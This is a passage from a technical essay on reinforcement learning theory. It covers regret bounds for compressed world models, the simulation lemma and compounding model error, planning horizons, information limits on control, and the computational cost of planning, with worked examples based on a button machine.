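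Γ is an upper limit on the information ratio. The ratio for an episode is the square of the agent's expected shortfall against the best policy for the simplified environment, divided by the information the episode provides about that environment. The limit means that an agent can't keep losing points without learning something. If Γ is 100, an agent that expects to fall short by 5 points must gain at least 25/100 = 0.25 nats.

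The square-root term in the bound, which we can call the learning term, follows from this limit. In each episode, the shortfall is at most √(Γ × information gained in that episode). The total information gained is at most R(D), and the sum of these per-episode limits is largest when the information is spread evenly across the K episodes, with R(D)/K in each. That gives K × √(Γ·R(D)/K) = √(Γ·K·R(D)).

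The rest of the bound is the error term, which accounts for the loss from planning with the wrong model. A typical Bellman update may be wrong by √D, and these errors can add up over H steps. The total is doubled because the agent may both underestimate the value of the best policy and overestimate the value of the one it chooses.

For the deterministic machine, let K = 1,000, H = 10 and Γ = 100. An agent that learns the complete table needs 256 bits, or 177.4 nats, so the learning term is √(100 × 1,000 × 177.4), or about 4,210 points. The maximum possible regret is 10,000 points. With a 50-nat compression, the learning term falls to about 2,240, but the bound also includes an error term of 20,000 × √D. Compression therefore lowers the bound only if √D is below 0.099, so D must be below about 0.0098.

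| What the agent learns | Nats | Distortion D | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The complete table | 177.4 | 0 | 4,210 |
| A compressed model | 50 | 0.001 | 2,870 |
| A compressed model | 50 | 0.01 | 4,240 |
| A compressed model | 50 | 0.04 | 6,240 |
| The rules and wiring, if it knows each component has two inputs | 51.5 | 0 | 2,270 |

The distortions of the compressed models are invented, because finding the real ones would require solving the compression problem for all 2²⁵⁶ tables. A limit of 0.0098 is strict, since an error of 10 percentage points about a single component in a single state can exceed it. Knowing that each component has two inputs is better than any of these compressions, because it reduces the information to about 50 nats without introducing error.

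Compression also helps an agent less when it has more episodes. The learning term grows with √K and the error term with K, so a small repeated mistake eventually hurts performance more than learning the rule would have. With 100,000 episodes, compression would help only if D were below about 0.0001.

All these figures are upper bounds, so a lower one doesn't prove that the agent will do better. The limit on Γ is also an assumption, which Arumugam and Van Roy leave to future work to prove. They suggest that Γ could be about H², ignoring constants and logarithms, based on a comparison of their result with known bounds for posterior sampling. For a horizon of ten, H² is 100.

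The bound also requires the set of policies to include every deterministic one, so an agent can't lower D by ignoring policies it would never use. A second version of the bound measures distortion only by the best achievable value of each action in each state. For an exact model of a finite environment, this reduces the information in the bound from order S²A to order SAH, again ignoring logarithms. With 16 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, it falls from 1,024 to 640. The reduction would be far greater with thousands of states and short episodes.

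### Agents with a limited number of bits

A designer may know how much information an agent can hold but not how much distortion to allow. For an agent limited to R bits, the bound becomes

√(Γ·K·R) + 2KH√D(R)

where D(R) is the smallest average distortion that a model of that size can achieve. R must again be in nats, so a limit of 72 bits corresponds to the 50-nat compression in the table. The guarantee applies to the best model that fits. In the multi-resolution environment, this would ideally contain as many of the most valuable machines as the agent has room for.

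A designer can also penalize the agent's use of information instead of limiting it. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023) simulate an agent that chooses among three options. It believes their average rewards are about −1, 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The agent maximizes its expected reward minus λ times the information about the environment that its choice uses.

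When λ is below 0.1, the agent explores all three options, much as in posterior sampling. As λ rises from 0.1 to 10, it stops choosing the worst option, then the middle one, until it always chooses the option it expects to be best. Above 10, its choices become increasingly random. This randomness is probably a side effect of stopping the calculation early. Always choosing the option with the best average uses no information about which environment is real, so an agent should be able to do it however large the penalty on information is.

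### Surrogate environments

Hao and Lattimore (2022), in *Regret Bounds for Information-Directed Reinforcement Learning*, take a similar approach but prove a bound on the information ratio. They divide all possible environments into groups. Within a group, the best policy for any environment loses at most ε in value when used in another. The agent then needs to learn only which group its environment belongs to. They also construct a simplified "surrogate" environment that depends only on the group.

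Over L episodes, the expected regret is at most

√(Γ·I·L) + Lε

where I is the information the agent gains about the group. For a finite environment whose rules may differ at every step, they show that I is at most SAH·log(4H²/ε). The corresponding limit for the whole environment is 2S²AH·log(SLH), so the surrogate saves a factor of about S. The shorter formula has one number for each state, action and step, whereas the full model has S probabilities for each. For the button machine with 1,000 episodes of ten presses and ε = 0.001, the limits are about 8,300 nats and 245,000 nats.

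Hao and Lattimore prove that the information ratio is at most 2SAH³, which is 128,000 for the machine, compared with the 100 we assumed earlier. Their setting is different, so we can't simply substitute one figure for the other. With 128,000, their final bound falls below the maximum possible regret only after more than 16 million episodes. The theorem therefore establishes how regret grows, but we can learn little from it about how an agent would do in its first few thousand episodes.

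Finding the surrogate requires a computationally intensive grid search, but Hao and Lattimore prove that ordinary posterior sampling has the same regret bound without ever using the surrogate. An agent may therefore benefit from much of the environment being irrelevant without deliberately ignoring any of it. This weakens the case for calculating an explicit compression, at least in finite environments where posterior sampling is practical.

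### Learning only what a task needs

An agent that learns from images has to discover which variables exist before it can decide which to keep. In *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use a neural network to compress images into a list of numbers, and train a mask that selects some of these numbers for the agent's policy. The selected numbers must predict the reward well, and a penalty on the mask's size discourages selecting more of them than necessary.

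The agent also tries to collect useful data by first learning a library of skills, then favouring those that reveal hidden differences. For example, lifting two cubes shows which is heavier. Without such probing, the network might have no evidence that weight matters.

In principle, the mask should keep the variables that directly affect the reward and the variables that affect those one step later. For an agent rewarded when A is on, it should keep A and B. But C affects B, so an agent that plans two presses ahead also needs to know C's setting. The definition therefore doesn't guarantee enough information for longer plans, though a learned mask may keep more than the definition requires.

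Feng and colleagues tested what the network kept in a simulated task where a robot stacks cubes. Simple probes could recover the positions and orientations of the cubes and the gripper, but not the cubes' size or whether the gripper was open. The researchers conclude that the network keeps what matters and discards the rest. But a robot has to open and close its gripper to stack anything, so a compressed model can also lack information that matters. The researchers say that such fine-grained signals are hard to capture with their training method.

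The policy's inputs also affected how the robot behaved. With only positions as input, the robot picked up one cube and placed it on the other. When the policy also received orientations, the robot sometimes took a shortcut and rotated one cube onto the other.

On most of the simulated robotics and movement tasks, agents using the method learned faster than agents using other world models. They did better than TD-MPC2, a leading alternative, at controlling a simulated cheetah and walker, but worse on a hard reaching task. After training on four tasks, such as opening a drawer and unlocking a door, they did better than the alternatives at opening a door and closing a drawer. In tests of transfer to new tasks, they often scored about 90% as high as an agent that received the true state. Removing the mask reduced transfer more than removing either of the other parts of the training objective.

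These results suggest that a smaller model can help with new tasks, apparently because it omits details that would mislead the policy. But the new tasks were similar to the old ones, and the agents trained on them before the final test. The agents could also add state variables with each task, so they weren't limited to the model they had learned for the first one.

### When the goal or the environment changes

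A model compressed for one goal may lack the information needed for another. The office robot described earlier keeps both the coffee and the mail 70% of the time, loses only the coffee 15% of the time and loses both 15% of the time. If it scores only when it delivers both, its compressed model can combine the last two outcomes into a single failure, because the robot needs to know only that it succeeds 70% of the time and fails 30% of the time.

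Suppose someone now asks the robot to deliver only the mail. The true chance of success is 85%, but the compressed model only narrows it to between 70% and 100%, because it doesn't record which failures include losing the mail. If another robot delivers the mail 80% of the time, the first robot can't use this model to decide which of them should go.

A change to the environment can cause the same problem. If a technician rewires A to respond to C instead of B, an agent that kept only A and B no longer has the information to predict A. Even a complete transition function may not be enough. For example, the robot's transition function doesn't determine what would happen if someone put a lid on its cup.

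These failures may be hard to notice in advance. The compressed model gives correct values for the old goal, so no test based on that goal will reveal what is missing.

### Why general agents still need the detail

An agent can learn only part of the model without contradicting the theorems about general agents, because those theorems require competence at many goals or under many changes. In the goal-depth theorem of Richens and colleagues, the goals include bets about every transition, so an agent that must do well at all of them can't ignore any common transition. The theorem of Richens and Everitt requires the agent to adapt to many changes, but the model we recover from the agent covers only variables that affect the utility. An agent with one narrow goal in a fixed environment doesn't meet the conditions of either theorem.

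Letcher and colleagues calculate how many goals it takes to rule out every model but one. They study agents that learn a value for each action in each state, separately for each goal. If these values are exact and we know the rewards and policies, each goal gives us one equation for each row of the transition function:

Σ P(s'|s,a) × [r(s',g) + γV(s',g)] = Q(s,a,g)

Here g is the goal, γ discounts later rewards, V(s',g) is the value of the next state, and Q(s,a,g) is the agent's value for the action. Only the probabilities P(s'|s,a) are unknown. With one goal, each row of the noisy machine has 16 unknown probabilities but only one such equation, so many transition functions fit. For almost all choices of reward functions, 16 goals are enough to identify the true transition function. Values for a single goal, even under every policy and discount, are not enough in general.

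One goal can be enough in a deterministic environment. Each action leads to a single state, so we only have to find the state whose value matches. This works for almost any reward function but fails when two states have the same value, as in the maze. An agent that considers only deterministic models can therefore leave very little out of its model without making errors, unless its reward treats different states alike. These results use the values of all the buttons, including those the agent would never press, which contain much more information than the n log₂m bits in its policy.

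Experiments with a simulated two-jointed arm suggest that agents may retain more than their goals require. Agents were trained to move the arm's tip to four positions, and a transition function was then recovered from their values. The values were inaccurate, with a normalized squared error of 0.57, but the error of the recovered model was only 0.00012. New policies trained entirely inside that model were nearly optimal at goals the agents had never seen, including reaching a particular velocity.

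In another environment, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, Letcher and colleagues recovered nearly the same model from agents trained on positions and agents trained on velocities. The two models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. The agents may have learned the same things, but some of the similarity may come from the recovery procedure, which fits a model of a particular form. The same doubt arises with probes powerful enough to add information that did not come from the agent.

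Both environments were small and deterministic, and nothing forced the agents to use fewer bits. An agent with a strict limit on bits would have more reason to discard details its current goals don't need. It can do without them if it will be able to explore again when its goal changes, as Feng and colleagues' agents did. If it has to act on a new goal using only its old records, it needs to learn the extra detail beforehand, even though much of it may never be useful.

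## Calculating how far an imperfect model supports planning

An agent that has to act on what it has learned so far plans with a model that is still slightly wrong. Its planning efficiency is how well its plans perform for a given amount of experience, stored information or computation. An agent can run short of one of these while having plenty of the others. We start with experience, because an agent with little of it has an inaccurate model.

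### Adding up the errors in a plan

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002, limits how much score an agent can lose by planning with an inaccurate model. The limit depends on the error in each row of the transition function. One convenient measure of this error is total variation, the most by which the model can be wrong about the probability of any set of next states. If the model gives two next states chances of 90% and 10%, and the true chances are 89% and 11%, the total variation is 0.01. Let ε be the largest such error in any row. The agent knows the scoring rule, which gives it between 0 and 1 point at each of H steps, depending on its state and the button it presses.

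Imagine following one policy in the real machine and in the model, side by side, from the same state and with chance events matched as closely as possible. The two runs separate with probability at most ε on each press, so after t presses they have separated with probability at most tε. They score the same until they separate, and after that their scores can differ by up to a point per step. The expected difference is therefore zero at the first step, at most ε at the second, at most 2ε at the third, and so on. Over H steps, the model misjudges the policy's value by at most

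ε × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (H−1)) = εH(H−1)/2

The agent chooses the plan with the highest total reward in the model. The model's estimate can be too low for the best plan and too high for the chosen one, by up to εH(H−1)/2 in each case, so the chosen plan's actual reward is at most εH(H−1) below the best plan's.

| Steps | Largest loss at ε = 0.01 | ε needed to keep the loss under 10% | Presses to learn the full table | Presses if the agent knows the wiring |
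|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 of 10 points | 0.011 | 1.9 million | 130,000 |
| 50 | 24.5 of 50 points | 0.002 | 58 million | 3.8 million |

Planning five times as far ahead requires about 30 times as much data, because the model has to be 5.4 times as accurate and the data needed grow with 1/ε². The numbers of presses are rough because they come from the earlier rule of thumb for the noisy machine. If the agent earns points for the state each press leads to, instead of the state it presses from, the limit becomes εH(H+1), which is 1.1 points for ten steps.

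A loss this large can happen. Suppose an agent earns half a point per step until a lamp jams, then one point per step if it jammed on and nothing if it jammed off. In the agent's model, each of two buttons has a 1% chance of jamming the lamp on and a 1% chance of jamming it off. In reality, button 1 has a 2% chance of jamming it on and never jams it off, and button 2 does the reverse. The model's error is only 0.01, but the buttons are identical in the model, so the agent may press button 2 every time. Over ten steps, it would then earn on average 0.85 points less than if it had always pressed button 1, which is close to the limit of 0.9.

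### Where the limit is too pessimistic

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, improve the calculation by noting that two runs that have already separated can't separate again. The chance that they have separated after t presses is at most 1 − (1−ε)^t, which is less than tε, and the model then misjudges a policy's value by at most

H − (1 − (1−ε)^H)/ε

For ε = 0.01, this reduces the largest loss from 24.5 points to 21.0 over 50 steps, and from 99 to 73 over 100 steps. Lobel and Parr prove that the corresponding bound on value errors for discounted rewards can't be improved without further assumptions. Their example, in which the model wrongly includes a small chance of permanently leaving a rewarding state, also works for a fixed number of steps.

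Many environments do satisfy further assumptions. If button 4 turns everything off and the model predicts this correctly, pressing it brings the two runs back together. If a policy presses button 4 on every fifth step, errors build up over only five steps at a time, so over 50 steps the model's estimate of the policy's score is off by at most 1 point instead of 12.25. Errors in the reward also affect the estimate less than errors in the transitions, because they don't compound. An error of 0.01 in the reward at each step adds up to only half a point over 50 steps.

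The simulation lemma also gives a much tighter guarantee for agents that carry a model into new environments. For ten presses, Mutti and colleagues limited the extra loss from the new environment's peculiarities to about 4 million times λ, where λ is the largest total error in any row of the shared model. The total variation in any row is therefore at most λ/2, and the lemma limits the loss to 45λ for an agent that has learned the shared model exactly. Their guarantee also has to cover an agent that estimates the shared model from training environments, which may explain some of the difference.

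### Planners that find the mistakes

The lemma depends on the error in the worst row, but developers usually train models to be accurate on average. This matters because a planner searches for the plan that scores highest in the model, and some plans score highly only because the model is wrong about them. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) call this simulator exploitation in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, and warn that a model with 99% average accuracy can still be wrong about one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly.

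In the four-button machine, a model could have 63 of its 64 rows exactly right and an error of 0.64 in the other. The average error would be 0.01, but the lemma would guarantee nothing over ten steps, because 0.64 × 90 = 57.6 is far more than the ten points available. If the mistake made button 3 look like an easy way to turn everything on, the agent would keep returning to the state where it expected that to work.

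A model's error may also grow over a long simulation, because after a few steps the model predicts from states it generated itself, which may be unlike any in its training data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a second simulation lemma that addresses part of this problem. It splits the error in a policy's predicted value into the model's error on the collected data and a term for how much the policy differs from the one that collected the data. A model is therefore most reliable for plans that resemble what the agent has already done, but the agent often most needs to evaluate other plans.

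Dann and colleagues treat training as a game. One player looks for the policy whose value in the model differs most from its real value, and the other adjusts the model to reduce that difference. Dann and colleagues prove that finding the worst policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward at each step measures the model's error there. The agent can then collect more data where this policy goes. In experiments on continuous control tasks, the method reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered most. Policies trained entirely in the resulting simulators came close to the best possible performance in the real environment.

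These results support the claim that it matters where a model is accurate. However, they do not show how quickly errors build up in the large world models that companies now train on video or text. If such a model predicts one step ahead well, that is only weak evidence that it can support a 50-step plan.

### When to plan less far ahead

An agent with a poor model can limit the damage by looking less far ahead. Suppose it will act for T steps but plans only for its score over the first h. It loses at most εh(h−1) points over those steps and at most one point on each remaining step, for a total of

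εh(h−1) + T − h

With T = 50 and ε = 0.02, this limit is 49 points if the agent plans for all 50 steps and 37 if it plans for 25. With ε = 0.01, the limit is lowest when the agent plans for all 50 steps. The calculation is crude because it assumes that the agent might score nothing after step h, but it shows that the best planning horizon depends on the model's accuracy.

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains the benefit of a short horizon as protection against overfitting, which is mistaking noise in limited data for a real pattern. A longer horizon gives the agent more policies to choose from, and with an inaccurate model, some will look good by chance.

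Suppose a short plan earns 10 points and 1,000 long plans each earn 8. If the model's estimates for the long plans have independent errors of about one point, the best-looking one will appear to earn about 11.2 points. An agent with a long horizon chooses it and gets 8, while an agent whose horizon is too short to consider the long plans gets 10. If more data halved the errors, the best-looking long plan would appear to earn only about 9.6 points, and the long horizon would do no harm.

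With an accurate model, a shorter planning horizon saves computation but can't improve the plan and may make it worse. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, identifies features of the rewards and transitions that limit how much worse. An agent can also vary its horizon from state to state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a method that learns how quickly errors accumulate around each state and plans further ahead where the model is better. In the paper's experiments, agents using this method learned good policies with less experience than agents using the alternatives.

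### How much control a few bits allow

An agent may also have too little information about the present state. In 2000, the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a limit on how much a controller can reduce the entropy of a system in one step. The reduction is at most

ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

Here ΔH(open) is the most entropy that any fixed action can remove from any starting distribution, and I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system's state X and the controller's action C.

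Suppose component A is equally likely to be on or off, and the agent has two buttons, one that leaves A alone and one that flips it. Neither button alone reduces the uncertainty about A, so the first term is zero. The agent can't see A, but a witness reports its setting correctly 80% of the time, which provides 0.28 bits of information. If the agent flips A whenever the witness reports that it is off, A ends up on 80% of the time and has an entropy of 0.72 bits. The agent has removed 0.28 bits, which is all the limit allows. A button that turns A off whatever its setting would remove the whole bit without the witness, and the first term accounts for this.

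Harwood and colleagues call this result illuminating but point out that it covers only one step and only the goal of reducing entropy. It also counts only what the agent knows about A's setting. The agent must already know which button flips A.

For knowledge of the buttons themselves, we can use Fano's inequality. If M answers are equally likely and an agent has an average of I bits of information about which is right, its chance of picking the right one is at most (I + 1)/log₂M. We can take the answers to be the 2³² possible cards in Harwood and colleagues' proof, which are equally likely to be optimal under a uniform prior. An agent with 8 bits of information about the machine therefore has at most a 9/32 chance, or about 28%, of finding the optimal card.

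That bound seems loose for an agent that lacks 24 of the 32 bits, because the inequality must also hold for an agent that learns the whole card a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, which averages 8 bits. If the agent's memory can never hold more than 8 bits, it can choose among only 256 cards, so its chance of having the optimal one is at most 256/2³², or about one in 17 million.

Neither figure limits the agent's score, because a card with a few wrong lines may score nearly as well as the optimal one. The rate-distortion function gives a more useful limit on how many lines can be right. With 8 bits, an agent can get about 10 of the 16 lines right on average, compared with 4 by guessing. To convert this into points, we would need to know how many points each wrong line loses. Prior knowledge relaxes the limit. For an agent that already knows the wiring and scores only if A is on after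 one press, the whole card contains just 8 bits.

### Predicting the cost of a search

Lutati (2025), in *The Agent Capability Problem*, proposes using information to predict whether an agent can solve a problem within its budget before it starts. The predicted cost is

(I_total / I_s) × C_s

where I_total is the information the agent needs, I_s is the information it gains per action, and C_s is the cost of an action. We used similar reasoning when we divided the machine's 74 bits by the 4 bits that a press can provide.

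Lutati defines I_total as the entropy of whether a candidate is an acceptable solution, which conflicts with the paper's claim that rare solutions require more information. Since a candidate is either acceptable or not, this entropy is at most 1 bit, and it falls towards zero as solutions become rare. The claim would be true of log₂(1/p), the information needed to pick out a solution when a fraction p of the candidates are acceptable.

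| Share of candidates that are solutions | Entropy of "is this one a solution?" | Bits needed to pick out a solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 16 | 0.34 | 4 |
| 1 in 1,024 | 0.011 | 10 |
| 1 in 4.3 billion (the optimal card) | 0.000000008 | 32 |

Lutati uses the same yes-or-no question to define I_s. Testing a candidate answers the question completely, so the test provides I_total bits. This gives a lower limit of one action, which is valid but useless because it stays the same however rare solutions are.

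Replacing the entropy with log₂(1/p) doesn't fully repair the formula. Suppose one of 16 candidates is right and the agent tests them one at a time. The first test provides 0.34 bits about which one it is, so the revised formula gives a minimum of 4/0.34, or about 12 tests, but the agent needs only 8.5 on average. Lutati's proof assumes that the expected gain per action never rises during the search, but here it rises to a full bit when two candidates remain. When each question halves the number of candidates, the revised formula correctly predicts four questions.

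Lutati tested the predictions on 750 random graphs, where the agent had to give each vertex one of three colours so that no two linked vertices had the same colour. The predictions used the entropy of the set of possible colourings instead of the yes-or-no entropy. They never exceeded the number of steps the search took, which Lutati takes as confirmation. But in every group of graphs, the average prediction was simply the number of vertices (8, 10, 12 or 15), and any search that colours one vertex per step needs at least that many steps. For graphs with 15 vertices, a change in the density of links reduced the number of steps a random search took from 47 to 39, but the prediction stayed at 15. The results therefore don't show that the formula measures difficulty beyond the size of the graph.

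The paper also assigns an infinite I_total to problems that are computationally hard to approximate and describes them as unsolvable on any budget. But a graph with 15 vertices has only about 14 million possible colourings, and an agent with enough time could check them all. The graph determines which colourings are valid, so an agent that can see it needs only computation, not more information, to find the answer.

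### Knowing the rules but not the answer

Even an agent with a perfect model can lack the computation it needs to plan. The deterministic machine with 20 components takes only about 470 bits to describe, but an agent that plans backward from the last step has to consider about 4 million combinations of state and button for every step.

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) measures computation and information together. For a fixed system, task and required level of performance, the least work is the smallest amount of computation that lets the system reach that level when given the most useful hint up to a given length. Work-bounded complexity is the length of the shortest hint that lets the system reach that level within a given amount of work. The system's grasp is the set of performance levels it can reach at each amount of work, with the length of the hint fixed.

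In the earlier example, a component comes on only after the right ten presses in a row. The agent can run an exact simulator but can't read its rules. There are 4¹⁰ = 2²⁰ possible sequences, so finding the right one may take about a million simulated runs. Each bit of a hint halves the remaining possibilities. An agent that can make w runs therefore needs a hint of 20 − log₂w bits, rounded up, which is 11 bits for 1,000 runs. Sunehag gives a general version of this example and cautions that the figures apply only to one search procedure. An agent that could read the simulator's rules might work out the sequence with hardly any search.

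A short calculation can sometimes replace a long simulation. Suppose that under button 1 of the deterministic four-component machine, every component comes on when exactly one of its pair was on. After two presses of button 1, A is on if exactly one of A and C was on at the start, because B affects A twice and the effects cancel. After four presses, all the effects cancel and everything is off, whatever the starting state. An agent that has noticed this can predict the result of 1,000 presses without simulating them. Sunehag applies the same rule to a long row of cells, where a cell's setting after 1,024 steps depends on only two of the starting cells. A step-by-step simulation would take about 525,000 updates. Discovering the shortcut also takes work, but the agent only has to do it once.

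Earlier learning can also reduce the number of attempts an agent needs. In another of Sunehag's examples, one version of a system finds a correct answer in 10% of attempts and another in 40%. To be 90% sure of success, the first needs 22 attempts and the second needs 5. Sunehag calls success through large amounts of work "grind".

These measures are easier to define than to calculate. One successful run gives an upper limit on the least work needed, but a lower limit requires proof that the system could not have succeeded with less, whatever hint it received. Sunehag also uses "knowledge" for what a system can work out within a given budget. By that definition, an agent with a perfect simulator and too little time doesn't know the ten-press sequence. Someone assessing an agent still needs to distinguish this lack of time from missing knowledge of the environment, because more experience won't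 help an agent whose model is already right, and an agent can't find out what an untried button does just by computing for longer.

### What planning costs people

People seem to limit their planning too. *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing* uses a default policy in which every action is equally likely. In the four-button machine, replacing this default with a single fixed button takes 2 bits of information for one state and 32 bits for all 16 states, whether or not the choices are good.

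The researchers assume that people weigh the effort of planning now against the reward they expect, after subtracting the effort of planning later. It is then often best to plan the next few actions in detail and leave later ones open. Someone packing for a flight has to think about getting to the airport, but can work out the route to the gate after passing security.

In the first experiment, 50 people moved a marker through 50 mazes. They could see each maze in full, so they had the knowledge they needed to plan. For each maze, the researchers calculated the cost of the best partial plan at the start and compared it with the time people took to make their first move. This cost predicted the times better than seven other measures, including the number of positions explored by a standard search algorithm, but it explained only 12% of the variation in average times between mazes.

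In the second experiment, 60 people solved similar mazes, and in half the rounds the marker jumped to another position. People took longer to move again when the best partial plan at the new position differed more from the one at the old position. But the distance the marker had jumped predicted the delays better than the difference between the plans did, so some of the delay may be the time people needed to find the marker again.

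### What replanning can repair

Planning again after every step does not change the limit on an agent's loss if the agent uses the same model and the same end point. The policies in the simulation lemma already choose each action after seeing the real state, so recalculating leads to the same choices.

Checking the state helps an agent that would otherwise follow a fixed list of actions. In the noisy machine, the chance of getting the usual result on ten presses in a row is only about 1.5%, so a list that depends on this will almost always fail. An agent that checks the state after each press can choose the best button for the state it is in.

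Replanning also helps if the agent corrects its model along the way. An agent that used the jamming lamp in many separate rounds would notice that button 2 only jams it off, and would switch to button 1. If it had just one lamp and one round, it might not discover this until the lamp was permanently off.

An agent with a poor model can plan a few steps, look at the result and plan again. This limits how far errors build up in each plan, but the agent may still miss anything that matters only beyond its planning horizon. In the deterministic machine, an agent that scores for A and plans two presses ahead will ignore D, however often it replans.

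A heuristic can estimate how good each state is in the long run, so the agent doesn't have to simulate what comes later. Sunehag cites a transformer that learned from the values a chess engine's search had assigned to moves. The transformer plays strongly without searching because the engine did that computation in advance. But an estimate like this can carry over errors from the model used to produce it, and unlike the model, it no longer applies once the goal changes.
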